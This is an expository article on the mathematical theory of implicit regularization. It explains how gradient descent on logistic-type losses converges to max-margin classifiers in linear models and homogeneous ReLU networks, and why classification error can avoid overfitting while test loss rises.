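# Implicit regularization and margin maximization in gradient descent, and why classification error can avoid overfitting

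## The puzzle of overparametrised classifiers and the terms needed to state it

Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well and the training objective does not distinguish between them. The best-understood case involves classifiers, functions that sort inputs into classes. When a linear classifier can separate its training examples, gradient descent, the standard training method, gradually moves its boundary towards the one that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Researchers call this distance the margin and the process margin maximization. Since 2017 they have used it to explain why a neural network with many more adjustable parameters than training examples can fit its training data perfectly and still classify new examples well, which older statistical theory gave no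 reason to expect.

### Scores, loss and classification error

Consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The classifier computes a single number from x, the score f(x), and assigns x to class +1 if the score is positive and to class −1 if it is negative. A linear classifier computes the score as a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = w·x. A neural network chains several layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear function between layers. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are the parameters, and training adjusts them to fit a training set of n labelled examples. A separate test set, not used in training, is used to measure how well the trained classifier performs on new data.

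Multiplying the score by the label gives the signed score m = y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Classification error is the fraction of examples with m below zero, so it depends only on the sign of m. A tiny change in the weights usually flips no signs, so the gradient of the classification error is usually zero and gradient descent cannot use it. Training therefore lowers a smooth substitute, here mostly the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), averaged over the training set. An example with m = 2 has a loss of 0.13, one with m = 0 has a loss of 0.69, and one with m = −5 has a loss of 5.01. With more than two classes, the network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score, and the logistic loss generalises to the cross-entropy loss.

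Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeats the step w ← w − η∇L(w). Here L is the training loss, η is a small positive step size, and the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the version commonly used in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

An overparametrised classifier has more parameters than training examples. It usually has enough to interpolate, which means classifying every training example as labelled, whatever the labels are. Many weight settings then reach zero training error, but they can give very different predictions on new inputs.

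### Margin and label noise

The margin of a classifier is the smallest signed score among its training examples. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles the margin without moving the boundary, so the margin means little until it is divided by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. For a linear classifier, this normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. With positive examples at (3, 1) and (1, 3) and negative examples at (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), the weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly with a normalised margin of 1. The weights (1, 1) also classify them correctly, with a normalised margin of 4/√2, or about 2.83, which is the largest possible.

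In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to the sums), multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. Such a network is homogeneous of order L, and its normalised margin is the margin divided by ‖w‖^L, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of all its weights.

The classifier with the largest normalised margin is the max-margin classifier. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the usual definition for the linear case, which is to minimise ‖w‖ subject to y·(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. Finding the shortest w with a margin of 1 is equivalent to finding the largest ratio of margin to length. This is the hard-margin support vector machine, a method much older than deep learning. It is named after the support vectors, the training examples that lie exactly at the margin and so determine the boundary.

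Real labels are sometimes wrong or uncertain. Label noise means labels that differ from the most probable class for their input, and experimenters usually create it by flipping labels at random. No classifier is always right on noisy data. The Bayes error is the lowest classification error any classifier can reach, and a classifier's excess error is the difference between its error and the Bayes error. If the input determines the true class, and one label in ten is flipped at random in both the training and test data, the Bayes error is 10%. A classifier that interpolates this training data fits both the flipped and the correct labels.

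### Why a perfect fit looked like a bad sign

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the set of functions that training selects from. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension k, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the set can assign every possible combination of labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents the standard bound, in which the gap is, with high probability, at most of the order of √(k log(n/k)/n), where n is the number of training examples. For networks whose units output only a sign, k grows no faster than about p log p, where p is the number of parameters. Such a bound is useful when n is much larger than p, but once p exceeds n, it allows any test error.

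Practitioners learned the same lesson as a U-shaped curve, in which test error first falls and then rises as models grow. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, and one with too many fits chance features of the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

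An experiment from 2016 made it hard to maintain that deep networks escape this rule because they have less capacity than their size suggests. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image, fitted all the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level for ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

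The same small network, trained on the true labels without explicit regularizers (techniques added to training to reduce overfitting), also reached 100% training accuracy, and this time classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Adding two regularizers, random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. A plainer network with three hidden layers and 1,735,178 parameters also fitted the true labels perfectly, but classified 52.39% of the test images correctly. So neither the number of parameters nor the training error predicts the test error well.

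Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. Their network projects the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, and has one ReLU threshold just below each projected point. Each unit is then active only for its own point and the points above it, so the equations for the output weights form a triangular system with no zeros on the diagonal, which always has a solution.

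The random labels count against one possible defence of the classical account, that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the functions a network can express. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if the reachable functions were few and simple, training and test error would have to stay close together. Random labels force the test error up to chance level, so the training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

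They also argue from noise. On data with a Bayes error of q, an interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a test error of at least q, so no valid bound on the gap between the two can fall below q, however many examples there are. None of this refutes the classical theorems. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires a simple class of functions, but a rich class may still do well on particular sources. The argument also does not rule out bounds that depend on the observed data, such as margin bounds, a point that Sterkenburg and colleagues credit to Mikhail Belkin.

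Belkin and his co-authors had meanwhile found that test error can fall again after following the U-shaped curve. In several kinds of model, it peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls as the model grows. They named this pattern double descent. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), reports that there are exact accounts of the curve for linear regression and some related models, but no complete theory for other models.

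### How the loss can rise while the error does not

Whether a network overfits can depend on whether one plots its loss or its classification error. For example, a linear classifier might give nine of ten test points a signed score of 2 and the tenth, which is on the wrong side of the boundary, a score of −0.5. The mean logistic loss is then 0.21 and the classification error is 10%. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the loss, but the boundary and the class assigned to each point stay the same.

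| Weights multiplied by | Signed score of the nine correct points | Signed score of the wrong point | Mean test loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | −5 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 100 | 200 | −50 | 5.00 | 10% |

The loss falls and then climbs without limit, which looks like typical overfitting, even though all four classifiers make the same decisions. As the weights grow, the loss on the nine correctly classified points soon gets close to zero. Almost all of the remaining loss then comes from the one misclassified point, and it grows in proportion to the size of the weights.

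Training produces this kind of growth by itself. Once every training example is classified correctly, larger weights always lower the training loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network (a type designed for images) on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of its last-layer weight vector doubled, from 13.6 to 27.54. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the classification error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that fall came while the network still misclassified some training images. By epoch 400 the training error was down to 0.07%, and from then on the held-out error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the held-out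 loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18.

Other networks behave similarly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of the data with 100 classes, fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was overfitting. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) traces a late rise in average test loss entirely to misclassified images. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, as in the ten-point example. Scaling the weights cannot explain the gains in accuracy, because it changes no decisions. The direction of the weights must also have changed, which is what the margin argument is about.

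### The three-step argument

Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) put the explanation together in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, a memo from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines dated 17 January. They took the core of it from work that Soudry and colleagues had posted three months earlier, which proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns a linear classifier towards the max-margin direction whenever the training data are separable.

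1. Gradient descent on the logistic or cross-entropy loss converges to a max-margin solution, from any starting point and without any penalty term in the loss.
2. A large margin on the training data keeps the classification error on new data low.
3. The second step holds for "low noise" data, by which the memo means, informally, data whose classes lie apart with a well-behaved margin between them. The precise versions are conditions on how often the label probabilities come close to one half.

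If all three hold, extra parameters need not do any harm. They increase the number of perfect fits, including many bad ones, but gradient descent does not pick among these at random. Margin bounds provide the guarantee for the fit it reaches, and they depend on the normalised margin instead of the number of parameters used in the classical bounds. Vardi describes how implicit regularization is supposed to explain good performance on new data through this same combination of a theorem about which solution the algorithm reaches and a bound for classifiers with a large margin.

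The first step began as a result about linear classifiers. To extend it to deep networks, Poggio and colleagues argued that near weights that give zero training loss, gradient descent on a deep network behaves qualitatively like gradient descent on a linear model. They described their standard of rigour as that of a physicist, not a mathematician. From the analogy they predicted that deep networks, like linear models, would overfit the loss but not the classification error, and they reported CIFAR-10 experiments in which growing networks did so. To deal with overfitting of the loss, they recommended early stopping, which means ending training before the fit is complete. Their claim concerned only why error does not rise with the number of parameters, and they left open why deep networks classify as accurately as they do.

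The first step is a mathematical claim about an algorithm, so the most direct evidence comes from proofs, first for linear classifiers and then for deep networks. Classifiers fitted without gradient descent also provide evidence, because they show whether the choice of algorithm affects test error. For the second step, statistical theorems bound test error by the margin, and comparisons of many trained networks show whether those with larger margins make fewer errors. Other theorems address the low-noise condition. Mathematicians have also analysed simplified models in which a known share of the training labels is wrong, and experimenters have deliberately flipped labels and then varied network size and training length.

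## Proofs that gradient descent finds the max-margin linear classifier

The first step of the argument is that gradient descent reaches one particular perfect fit, although the loss contains no penalty that favors it. Such a result is easiest to prove for the square loss, where a little algebra gives the exact endpoint. The logistic loss needs a longer proof, and unlike with the square loss, the final classifier does not depend on the starting weights.

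### The square loss and the minimum-norm solution

Let the rows of a matrix X be the n training inputs, and let y be the vector of their targets, which for a classifier can be the labels +1 and −1. The square loss ½‖Xw − y‖² is zero exactly when every score equals its target. If there are more weights than examples, and no input is a weighted sum of the others, infinitely many w make the loss zero.

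The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the current error on it. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds some weighted sum of the inputs to w. If training starts at zero, w is always such a sum, w = Xᵀa, for some list a of n coefficients. A perfect fit of this form must satisfy XXᵀa = y, which has only one solution, so training ends at

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

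No perfect fit has a smaller norm than the endpoint w, which is therefore called the minimum-norm solution. Zhao proves this by writing any other perfect fit as w + z, where Xz = 0. The vector z is then perpendicular to every training input and so also to w, which gives ‖w + z‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖z‖².

The smallest example has one training input, (1, 2), with target 5. The perfect fits are the points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2). From (0, 0), the weights move to (1, 2). From (5, 0), they don't move, because the score is already 5 and the gradient is zero. From (0, 5), where the score is 10, they move to (−1, 3). In each case the endpoint is the perfect fit nearest to the start. All three endpoints fit the training example, but they give the new input (1, 0) scores of 1, 5 and −1, so the third puts it in a different class from the other two.

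Ridge regression, a much older method, adds the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, and its solution also approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks to zero. In the example, ridge regression gives the weights (1, 2)·5/(5 + λ), which approach (1, 2). Gradient flow, which is idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starts at zero and reaches (1, 2)·(1 − e^(−5t)) after time t. It passes through the same points as ridge regression, with early times corresponding to large penalties. Poggio and colleagues use this correspondence when they treat the number of training steps as a regularizer, with λ roughly inversely proportional to that number.

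The square loss has two drawbacks for classification. The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts, and the minimum-norm solution gives every training example a signed score of exactly 1, whereas the max-margin classifier only requires a score of at least 1. The two solutions are the same when every training example is a support vector, which happens in some of the high-dimensional models discussed later.

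### The logistic loss has no finite minimum

From here on, we replace each input x by y·x, so every label becomes +1 and the signed score is w·x. Logarithms are natural.

The slope of the logistic loss at a signed score m is −1/(1 + e^m). Each gradient step therefore adds every training input to w, multiplied by the step size and by the input's "pull", 1/(1 + e^m). The pull shrinks as the score grows, from 0.5 for an example on the boundary to 0.0067 for one with a score of 5, but it never reaches zero.

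If the data are separable, some vector v gives every training example a positive score. The step direction is a sum of inputs with positive coefficients, so its dot product with v is positive for any weights w. The gradient is therefore never zero, and the loss has no minimum at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero. This requires every coefficient to shrink to zero, so every score, and therefore the length of w, must grow without limit.

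Overparametrised linear classifiers easily meet the separability assumption. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, Xw = y has a solution for every list of labels y, so any labelling is separable, even one with wrong labels.

The weights themselves have no limit, but their direction may have one, and for a linear classifier only the direction affects decisions. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues identifies this direction. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any step size below a bound set by the data and the loss,

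w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps and ŵ is the hard-margin solution, the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example. The residual ρ(t) grows at most like log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The possible exceptions are special arrangements that have probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. In either case ŵ log t eventually dwarfs the residual, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

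The result extends to several classes with the cross-entropy loss. Each class k has its own weight vector, which grows like ŵₖ log t for almost all separable datasets. The vectors ŵₖ have the smallest total squared length among those that give the correct class a score at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example.

### Why the limit is the max-margin direction

The core of the proof is a comparison of pulls, which can be followed in four steps.

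1. At large scores the pull 1/(1 + e^m) is almost exactly e^(−m). This is the exponential tail of the loss.
2. Suppose that w(t) settles into a direction u while its length g grows. An example whose distance from the boundary is a then has a pull of about e^(−ga). If two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5, the farther one has e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the nearer one's pull when g is 10, and 0.005% when g is 20. In the end, only the examples closest to the boundary count.
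3. From then on, each step adds almost nothing but positive multiples of these closest examples. Since the weights grow without limit, whatever they contained earlier becomes negligible. The limiting direction is therefore a non-negative combination of the closest examples.
4. Rescale this limit so that the closest examples have a score of exactly 1. The result has the form Σαₙxₙ, where no coefficient αₙ is negative and αₙ is zero for every example with a score above 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, applied to the problem of finding the shortest w with all scores at least 1. That problem is convex, so any point that meets the conditions is the optimum. The limit is therefore ŵ, and the closest examples are its support vectors.

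This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which a full proof has to establish. Soudry and colleagues prove it by writing down the expected solution and bounding the distance from w(t) to it. Their shorter proof covers gradient flow on the exponential loss e^(−m) for almost every dataset. It tracks the difference r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃, where w̃ is a fixed vector chosen so that e^(−w̃·x) equals the coefficient α of each support vector x.

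The rate of change of ½‖r‖² has two parts. Each support vector contributes (α/t)·z(e^(−z) − 1), where z = r·x, and this is never positive because z and e^(−z) − 1 have opposite signs. The remaining examples together contribute at most a constant times t^(−θ), where θ is their smallest score under ŵ. Since θ is greater than 1, these contributions add up to a finite amount over all time. So r stays bounded, and the direction converges. The same argument works for finite steps and the logistic loss, but it requires more bounds.

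The factor log t comes from the same calculation. When the weights are near ŵ log t, a support vector has a score of about log t and a pull of about 1/t. Steps of size 1/t add up to about log t.

### Why the start and the step size drop out

The starting weights and the step size affect only the residual. In gradient flow, multiplying the step size by η speeds up training by a factor of η, which replaces log t with log(ηt) and so adds only the constant log η. The starting weights can have a permanent effect on w, as with the square loss, because gradient descent never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to all the inputs. But here the rest of w grows without limit, so that part becomes a shrinking share of w.

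The influence of the starting weights may take extremely long to fade. Soudry and colleagues consider a single training example at (1, 0) with the exponential loss. Under gradient flow, the first weight is log(t + c), where c depends on the start, and the second keeps its initial value. If the weights start at (0, 5), they point about 20° away from the max-margin direction at time one million and about 10° away at time 10¹². They don't come within 1° until about time 10¹²⁴. The classifier at any realistic stopping time may therefore depend on the starting weights, even though the limit does not.

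The bound on the step size is unnecessary for the logistic loss. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (Wu and Braverman, 2023) proves that the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. With the exponential loss, large steps can make training diverge. Research on large step sizes continues, for instance in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2026).

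The choice of algorithm matters more. In simulations by Soudry and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) led to the same boundary as plain gradient descent, while the Adam optimiser led to a different one.

### A worked example and the speed of convergence

To illustrate the theorem, Soudry and colleagues used a two-dimensional dataset whose max-margin classifier is known. The support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in the positive class, and (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) in the negative class. The other 12 points are random and lie farther from the boundary.

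The hard-margin solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). It gives both positive support vectors a score of 1, since 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. It is also a non-negative combination of them, ¼(0.5, 1.5) + ¼(1.5, 0.5). Its length is 1/√2, so the margin is 1/‖ŵ‖ = √2, or about 1.41.

Suppose the weights w point in a slightly wrong direction, such as (6, 8), with length 10. The two positive support vectors then have scores of 15 and 13. The second vector, (1.5, 0.5), is closer to the boundary, so it pulls e² (about 7.4) times as strongly as the first. It adds more to the first weight than to the second, which turns w back towards the diagonal. If w is twice as long but points in the same direction, the scores are 30 and 26, and the second vector pulls about 55 times as strongly. As the weights grow, the correction becomes more one-sided, but both pulls become much weaker, so w turns more slowly.

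Convergence is therefore slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, because the support vectors have scores of about log t and so losses of about e^(−log t) = 1/t. The direction differs from its limit by roughly ρ(t)/log t, so the gap between the current margin and the maximum shrinks only like 1/log t. The table applies these rates to the example, computing the length of the weights from the leading term ŵ log t.

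| Step | Length of the weights | Training loss, relative to step 1,000 | Margin gap, relative to step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 1/1,000 | 1/2 |
| 10¹² | 19.5 | 1/1,000,000,000 | 1/4 |

Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training error reaches zero and the loss looks flat. Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason why continued training can help. But at this rate, a network trained for a practical length of time may still be far from its max-margin limit.

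The steps become so small because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, compensated by dividing each gradient by the current loss and using step sizes of 1/√(t + 1). For linear classifiers with the exponential loss, they proved that the margin gap then closes at least as fast as log t/√t. They also tested a similar method on neural networks, dividing the gradient by its length. A 28-layer network trained this way had a test error of 6.93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.90% for ordinary gradient descent. This is weak evidence for an effect of the margin, since the normalised method also speeds up training. Standard stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay had a lower error than both, at 4.45%.

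### Why test loss keeps rising after the error has settled

The formula for w(t) also implies that the mean test loss grows like log t if the max-margin classifier ŵ misclassifies even one test point. Suppose ŵ·x = −a for such a point, where a > 0. Its signed score during training is then about −a log t. The logistic loss of a very negative score is close to the size of the score, so the point's loss is about a log t. Test points that ŵ classifies correctly have positive scores that grow like log t, so their losses go to zero.

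In the example above, a positive test point at (1, −2) has ŵ·x = −0.5. If we ignore the residual, its score falls from −3.45 at step 1,000 to −6.91 at step 1,000,000, and its loss rises from 3.48 to 6.91. It counts as one classification error at both steps.

The classification error depends only on the direction of w, which converges. The error on a finite test set therefore eventually stops changing and equals that of the max-margin classifier, unless some test points lie exactly on that classifier's boundary. For this reason, Soudry and colleagues advise using the error on held-out data, rather than the loss, to decide when to stop training. Their CIFAR-10 network behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover deep networks.

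None of this implies that the error is low, or that it falls as it approaches its limit. Soudry and colleagues expect the error to improve with the margin "for many datasets", but do not prove it.

### Which losses lead to the max-margin classifier

The second step of the proof relied on the exponential tail, which makes the pull of all but the closest examples negligible. Nacson and colleagues found that the tail need not be exponential, but the pull must fall faster than any inverse power of the score. Their general theorem also has some technical conditions and assumes that the directions of both the weights and the gradient converge.

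Their counterexample uses a loss equal to 1/m for scores m above 1, so its derivative has magnitude 1/m². There are two positive training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), for which ŵ = (1, 0.5). If gradient flow found the max-margin direction, the first weight would therefore end up twice as large as the second. Instead, the weights grow at rates 1/w₁² and 1/(2w₂²), which makes them grow like the cube roots of 3t and 1.5t. Their ratio tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26, and the margin tends to about 0.78 instead of the maximum of 0.89. With the exponential loss, the same calculation gives weights that grow like log t and ½ log 4t, and their ratio tends to 2.

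The results differ because the slopes of the two losses shrink differently as scores grow. For the weights to keep growing in the direction (1, 0.5), the loss must be four times as steep at the first example's score as at the second's. With an exponential tail, this requires the first score to be lower by log 4, or 1.39. That fixed difference becomes negligible as both scores grow, so the two examples end up at practically the same distance from the boundary. With the 1/m loss, the first score must be half the second, however large both become, so the distances cannot be equal.

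The hinge loss, usually associated with support vector machines, fails for another reason. It is zero for every score of at least 1, so once all training examples reach that score, the gradient vanishes and training stops at finite weights that depend on the starting weights. Support vector machines normally add an explicit penalty on the weights to this loss.

| Loss | Pull at a large signed score m | Where gradient descent leads on separable data |
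|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exponential | about e^(−m) | Max-margin direction, from any start |
| 1/m | 1/m² | In general, another direction |
| Hinge | 0 | In general, finite weights that depend on the start |

With a fixed step size, no tail that leads to the max-margin direction gives a better general rate than the exponential one. For a pull of e^(−m^ν) with ν between ¼ and 1, the margin gap also closes like 1/log t, but with a constant that grows as ν shrinks. With ν above 1, the guaranteed rate is only 1/(log t)^(1/ν). Nacson and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the logistic loss works well in practice, though they say they have no intuitive explanation for it.

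An explicit penalty can lead to the same classifier. Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie showed in 2004 that the direction of the minimiser of a logistic-type loss plus λ‖w‖² approaches the max-margin direction as λ goes to zero. Similarly, the ridge regression solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as its penalty goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction without any penalty.

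### The same classifier can have a high or low test error

The theorem concerns only the training data. It assumes nothing about where the examples come from, whether their labels are correct, or how they relate to new examples.

An overparametrised linear model can usually separate a training set even when the labels are random. Gradient descent then converges to the max-margin classifier, as the theorem guarantees, but the test error is at chance level. Convergence to the max-margin classifier therefore cannot by itself explain a low test error.

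Even when all the training labels are correct, the max-margin classifier can misclassify new inputs. If the training set contains only the four support vectors of the worked example, gradient descent converges to the rule that assigns a point to the positive class when x₁ + x₂ is positive. If this is also the true rule, the test error is zero. But the four labels are equally consistent with a true rule that depends only on the sign of x₁. In that case, if new inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, the learned classifier is wrong on a quarter of them. A classifier with weights (1, 0) would make no errors, although its margin on the training data is only 0.5 instead of 1.41.

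The max-margin classifier also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying the second coordinate of the four examples by 20 leaves only (1.5, 10) and its negative as support vectors. In the original units, the learned rule then depends almost entirely on x₂, and the weight on x₁ is only 0.0075 times the weight on x₂. Both versions of the data contain the same information, and both classifiers fit it perfectly. Whether a large margin helps depends on whether distance in the chosen coordinates is related to the true classes.

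A similar choice arises when a classifier has a constant term b, so that its boundary need not pass through the origin. The theorem still applies if we treat b as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. But gradient descent then finds the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone, so the two can place the boundary differently. Zhao calls the link between maximum margin and test performance "an important clue, not a complete explanation of generalization".

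## Proofs about margins in deep networks

For a linear classifier, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction from any starting point. The proof relies on the scores being linear in the weights and the margin problem being convex. Neither is true of networks with hidden layers, and without convexity, a point that meets the first-order conditions may not be optimal. In 2018, Poggio and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by treating a deep network as approximately linear near the end of training. Their argument has a gap, but later proofs that analyze the network without this approximation establish part of what they tried to show.

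### The linearisation argument of 2018

Poggio and colleagues based their argument on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss in different directions. When an overparametrised network fits every target exactly under the square loss, some of these eigenvalues are zero, so the loss has no curvature in some directions. The same is true of a linear model with more weights than examples, where these directions are perpendicular to all the training inputs. They concluded that gradient descent near such a minimum of the network's loss is "topologically equivalent" to gradient descent on a linear model, and that the linear results on minimum norm and maximum margin therefore also apply to deep networks.

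Topological equivalence is too weak to extend the max-margin theorem from one system to another, because the theorem is about a direction and equivalent systems can approach their limits from different directions. Two systems are topologically equivalent if a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other, and such a map may stretch and bend them. Suppose that in one system x and y both shrink at rate 1, while in another x shrinks at rate 1 and y at rate 3. The map from (x, y) to (x, y³) makes the two equivalent. Starting from (1, 1), the first system stays on the diagonal as it approaches the origin. In the second, the ratio of y to x falls to 0.0025 by time 3, so the trajectory approaches the origin along the x-axis.

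The zero eigenvalues cause a further difficulty because the linear approximation predicts no motion along the corresponding flat directions. Such motion can lead to other perfect fits, so it helps determine which fit training selects. The January memo acknowledges that the behaviour in these directions depends on the non-linear terms, and simply assumes that it is stable.

The cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights to linearise around. Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) therefore added a small penalty λ‖W‖² on each layer's weights in *Theory IIIb*, a revised memo from June. The penalty gives the loss such a minimum and, they argued, removes the zero eigenvalues. They could then apply the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a classical result that a smooth system is topologically equivalent to its linear approximation near such a point. Finally, they let λ go to zero.

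This theorem has little to do with margins. Near a stable equilibrium without zero eigenvalues, all gradient systems with the same number of weights are equivalent. The theorem therefore implies that nearby weights converge to the equilibrium, but it does not determine where the equilibrium is or how large its margin is. The equivalence also holds only in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. As λ shrinks, the equilibrium moves off to infinity, and the argument does not show that the path of unpenalised gradient descent stays in that neighbourhood.

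Colin Wei and co-authors proved that in homogeneous networks, the weights that minimise the penalised loss approach the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. The result applies to global minimisers, which gradient descent may not find.

The experiments in the January memo tested a different part of the argument. Poggio and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 epochs, and then added random noise to the weights every 100 epochs. The training loss recovered each time, while the test loss and the norm of the weights kept growing. One would expect this if the loss has flat directions, but it is not evidence about margins.

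In the June memo, Poggio and colleagues no longer claimed that deep networks trained with the square loss reach a minimum-norm solution. For exponential-type losses, they claimed only a local maximum margin, with a separate one for each minimum. In *Theory III*, which replaces the earlier versions, Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019) instead wrote each layer's weights as a length times a matrix of length 1 and followed how the normalised matrices change during training.

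The argument that the margin rises assumes that one training example eventually dominates the gradient. That assumption fails when several support vectors tie for the smallest margin, as in the two-dimensional example of the linear theorem. Still, tracking the length and direction of the weights separately turned out to be the right idea.

### The theorem of Lyu and Li

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous proof that covers deep ReLU networks. It has three main assumptions:

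- **Homogeneity.** The network is homogeneous of some order L, as fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are.
- **An exponential-type loss.** This includes the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses.
- **Separation.** At some point in training, the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. If S is the sum of the exponential losses e^(−m) over the training set, S < 1 is enough, because every term is then below 1 and every signed score m is positive.

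The theorem makes no assumption about the network's width or starting weights, and like the linear theorem, it applies even if the labels are random. The proof covers gradient flow for ReLU networks. Lyu and Li also analyze ordinary gradient descent with small steps, but only for networks whose output is twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU.

The normalised margin itself can dip for short periods. Lyu and Li therefore track a smoothed version,

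γ̃ = log(1/S) / ‖w‖^L,

where w contains all the weights. If the smallest signed score is m_min, then S lies between e^(−m_min) and n·e^(−m_min), so log(1/S) lies between m_min − log n and m_min. With 50,000 examples, log n is 10.8, so the smoothed margin is within 11% of the true one when the smallest score is 100. The two converge as the weights grow.

### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The proof for the exponential loss uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem. Let g be the length of w and u its direction, and let a prime denote the rate of change over time.

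1. Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity Σ e^(−mᵢ)∇mᵢ, where mᵢ is the signed score of example i. The loss S falls at a rate equal to the square of the speed.
2. The velocity has a radial part, which changes the length g, and a tangential part, which changes the direction u. The squared speed is therefore (g′)² + g²‖u′‖².
3. Homogeneity determines the radial part. Because mᵢ grows like the L-th power of the length, w·∇mᵢ = L·mᵢ, a fact known as Euler's theorem. This gives g·g′ = L·Σ e^(−mᵢ)mᵢ. Every score is at least log(1/S), so g·g′ is at least L·S·log(1/S), which is positive once S < 1.
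4. Dividing the equation for the squared speed by g·g′ and using this bound gives

(log γ̃)′ ≥ L·‖u′‖² / (log g)′.

The right-hand side is never negative, so the smoothed margin never falls. If the weights only grew in norm, the loss would fall at least fast enough to keep the smoothed margin constant. Whenever the weights also change direction, the loss falls faster and the smoothed margin rises.

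A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its score is a·b·x, and its only training example is x = 1 with label +1. The network is homogeneous of order 2, and its normalised margin is ab/(a² + b²), which is largest, at 0.5, when a = b. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. If the weights start at (a, b) = (3, 1), this difference stays at 8 but becomes small compared with a² + b². The margin rises from 0.3 to 0.464 at time 1,100, when the score is 10, and to 0.490 at about time 12.5 million, when the score is 20.

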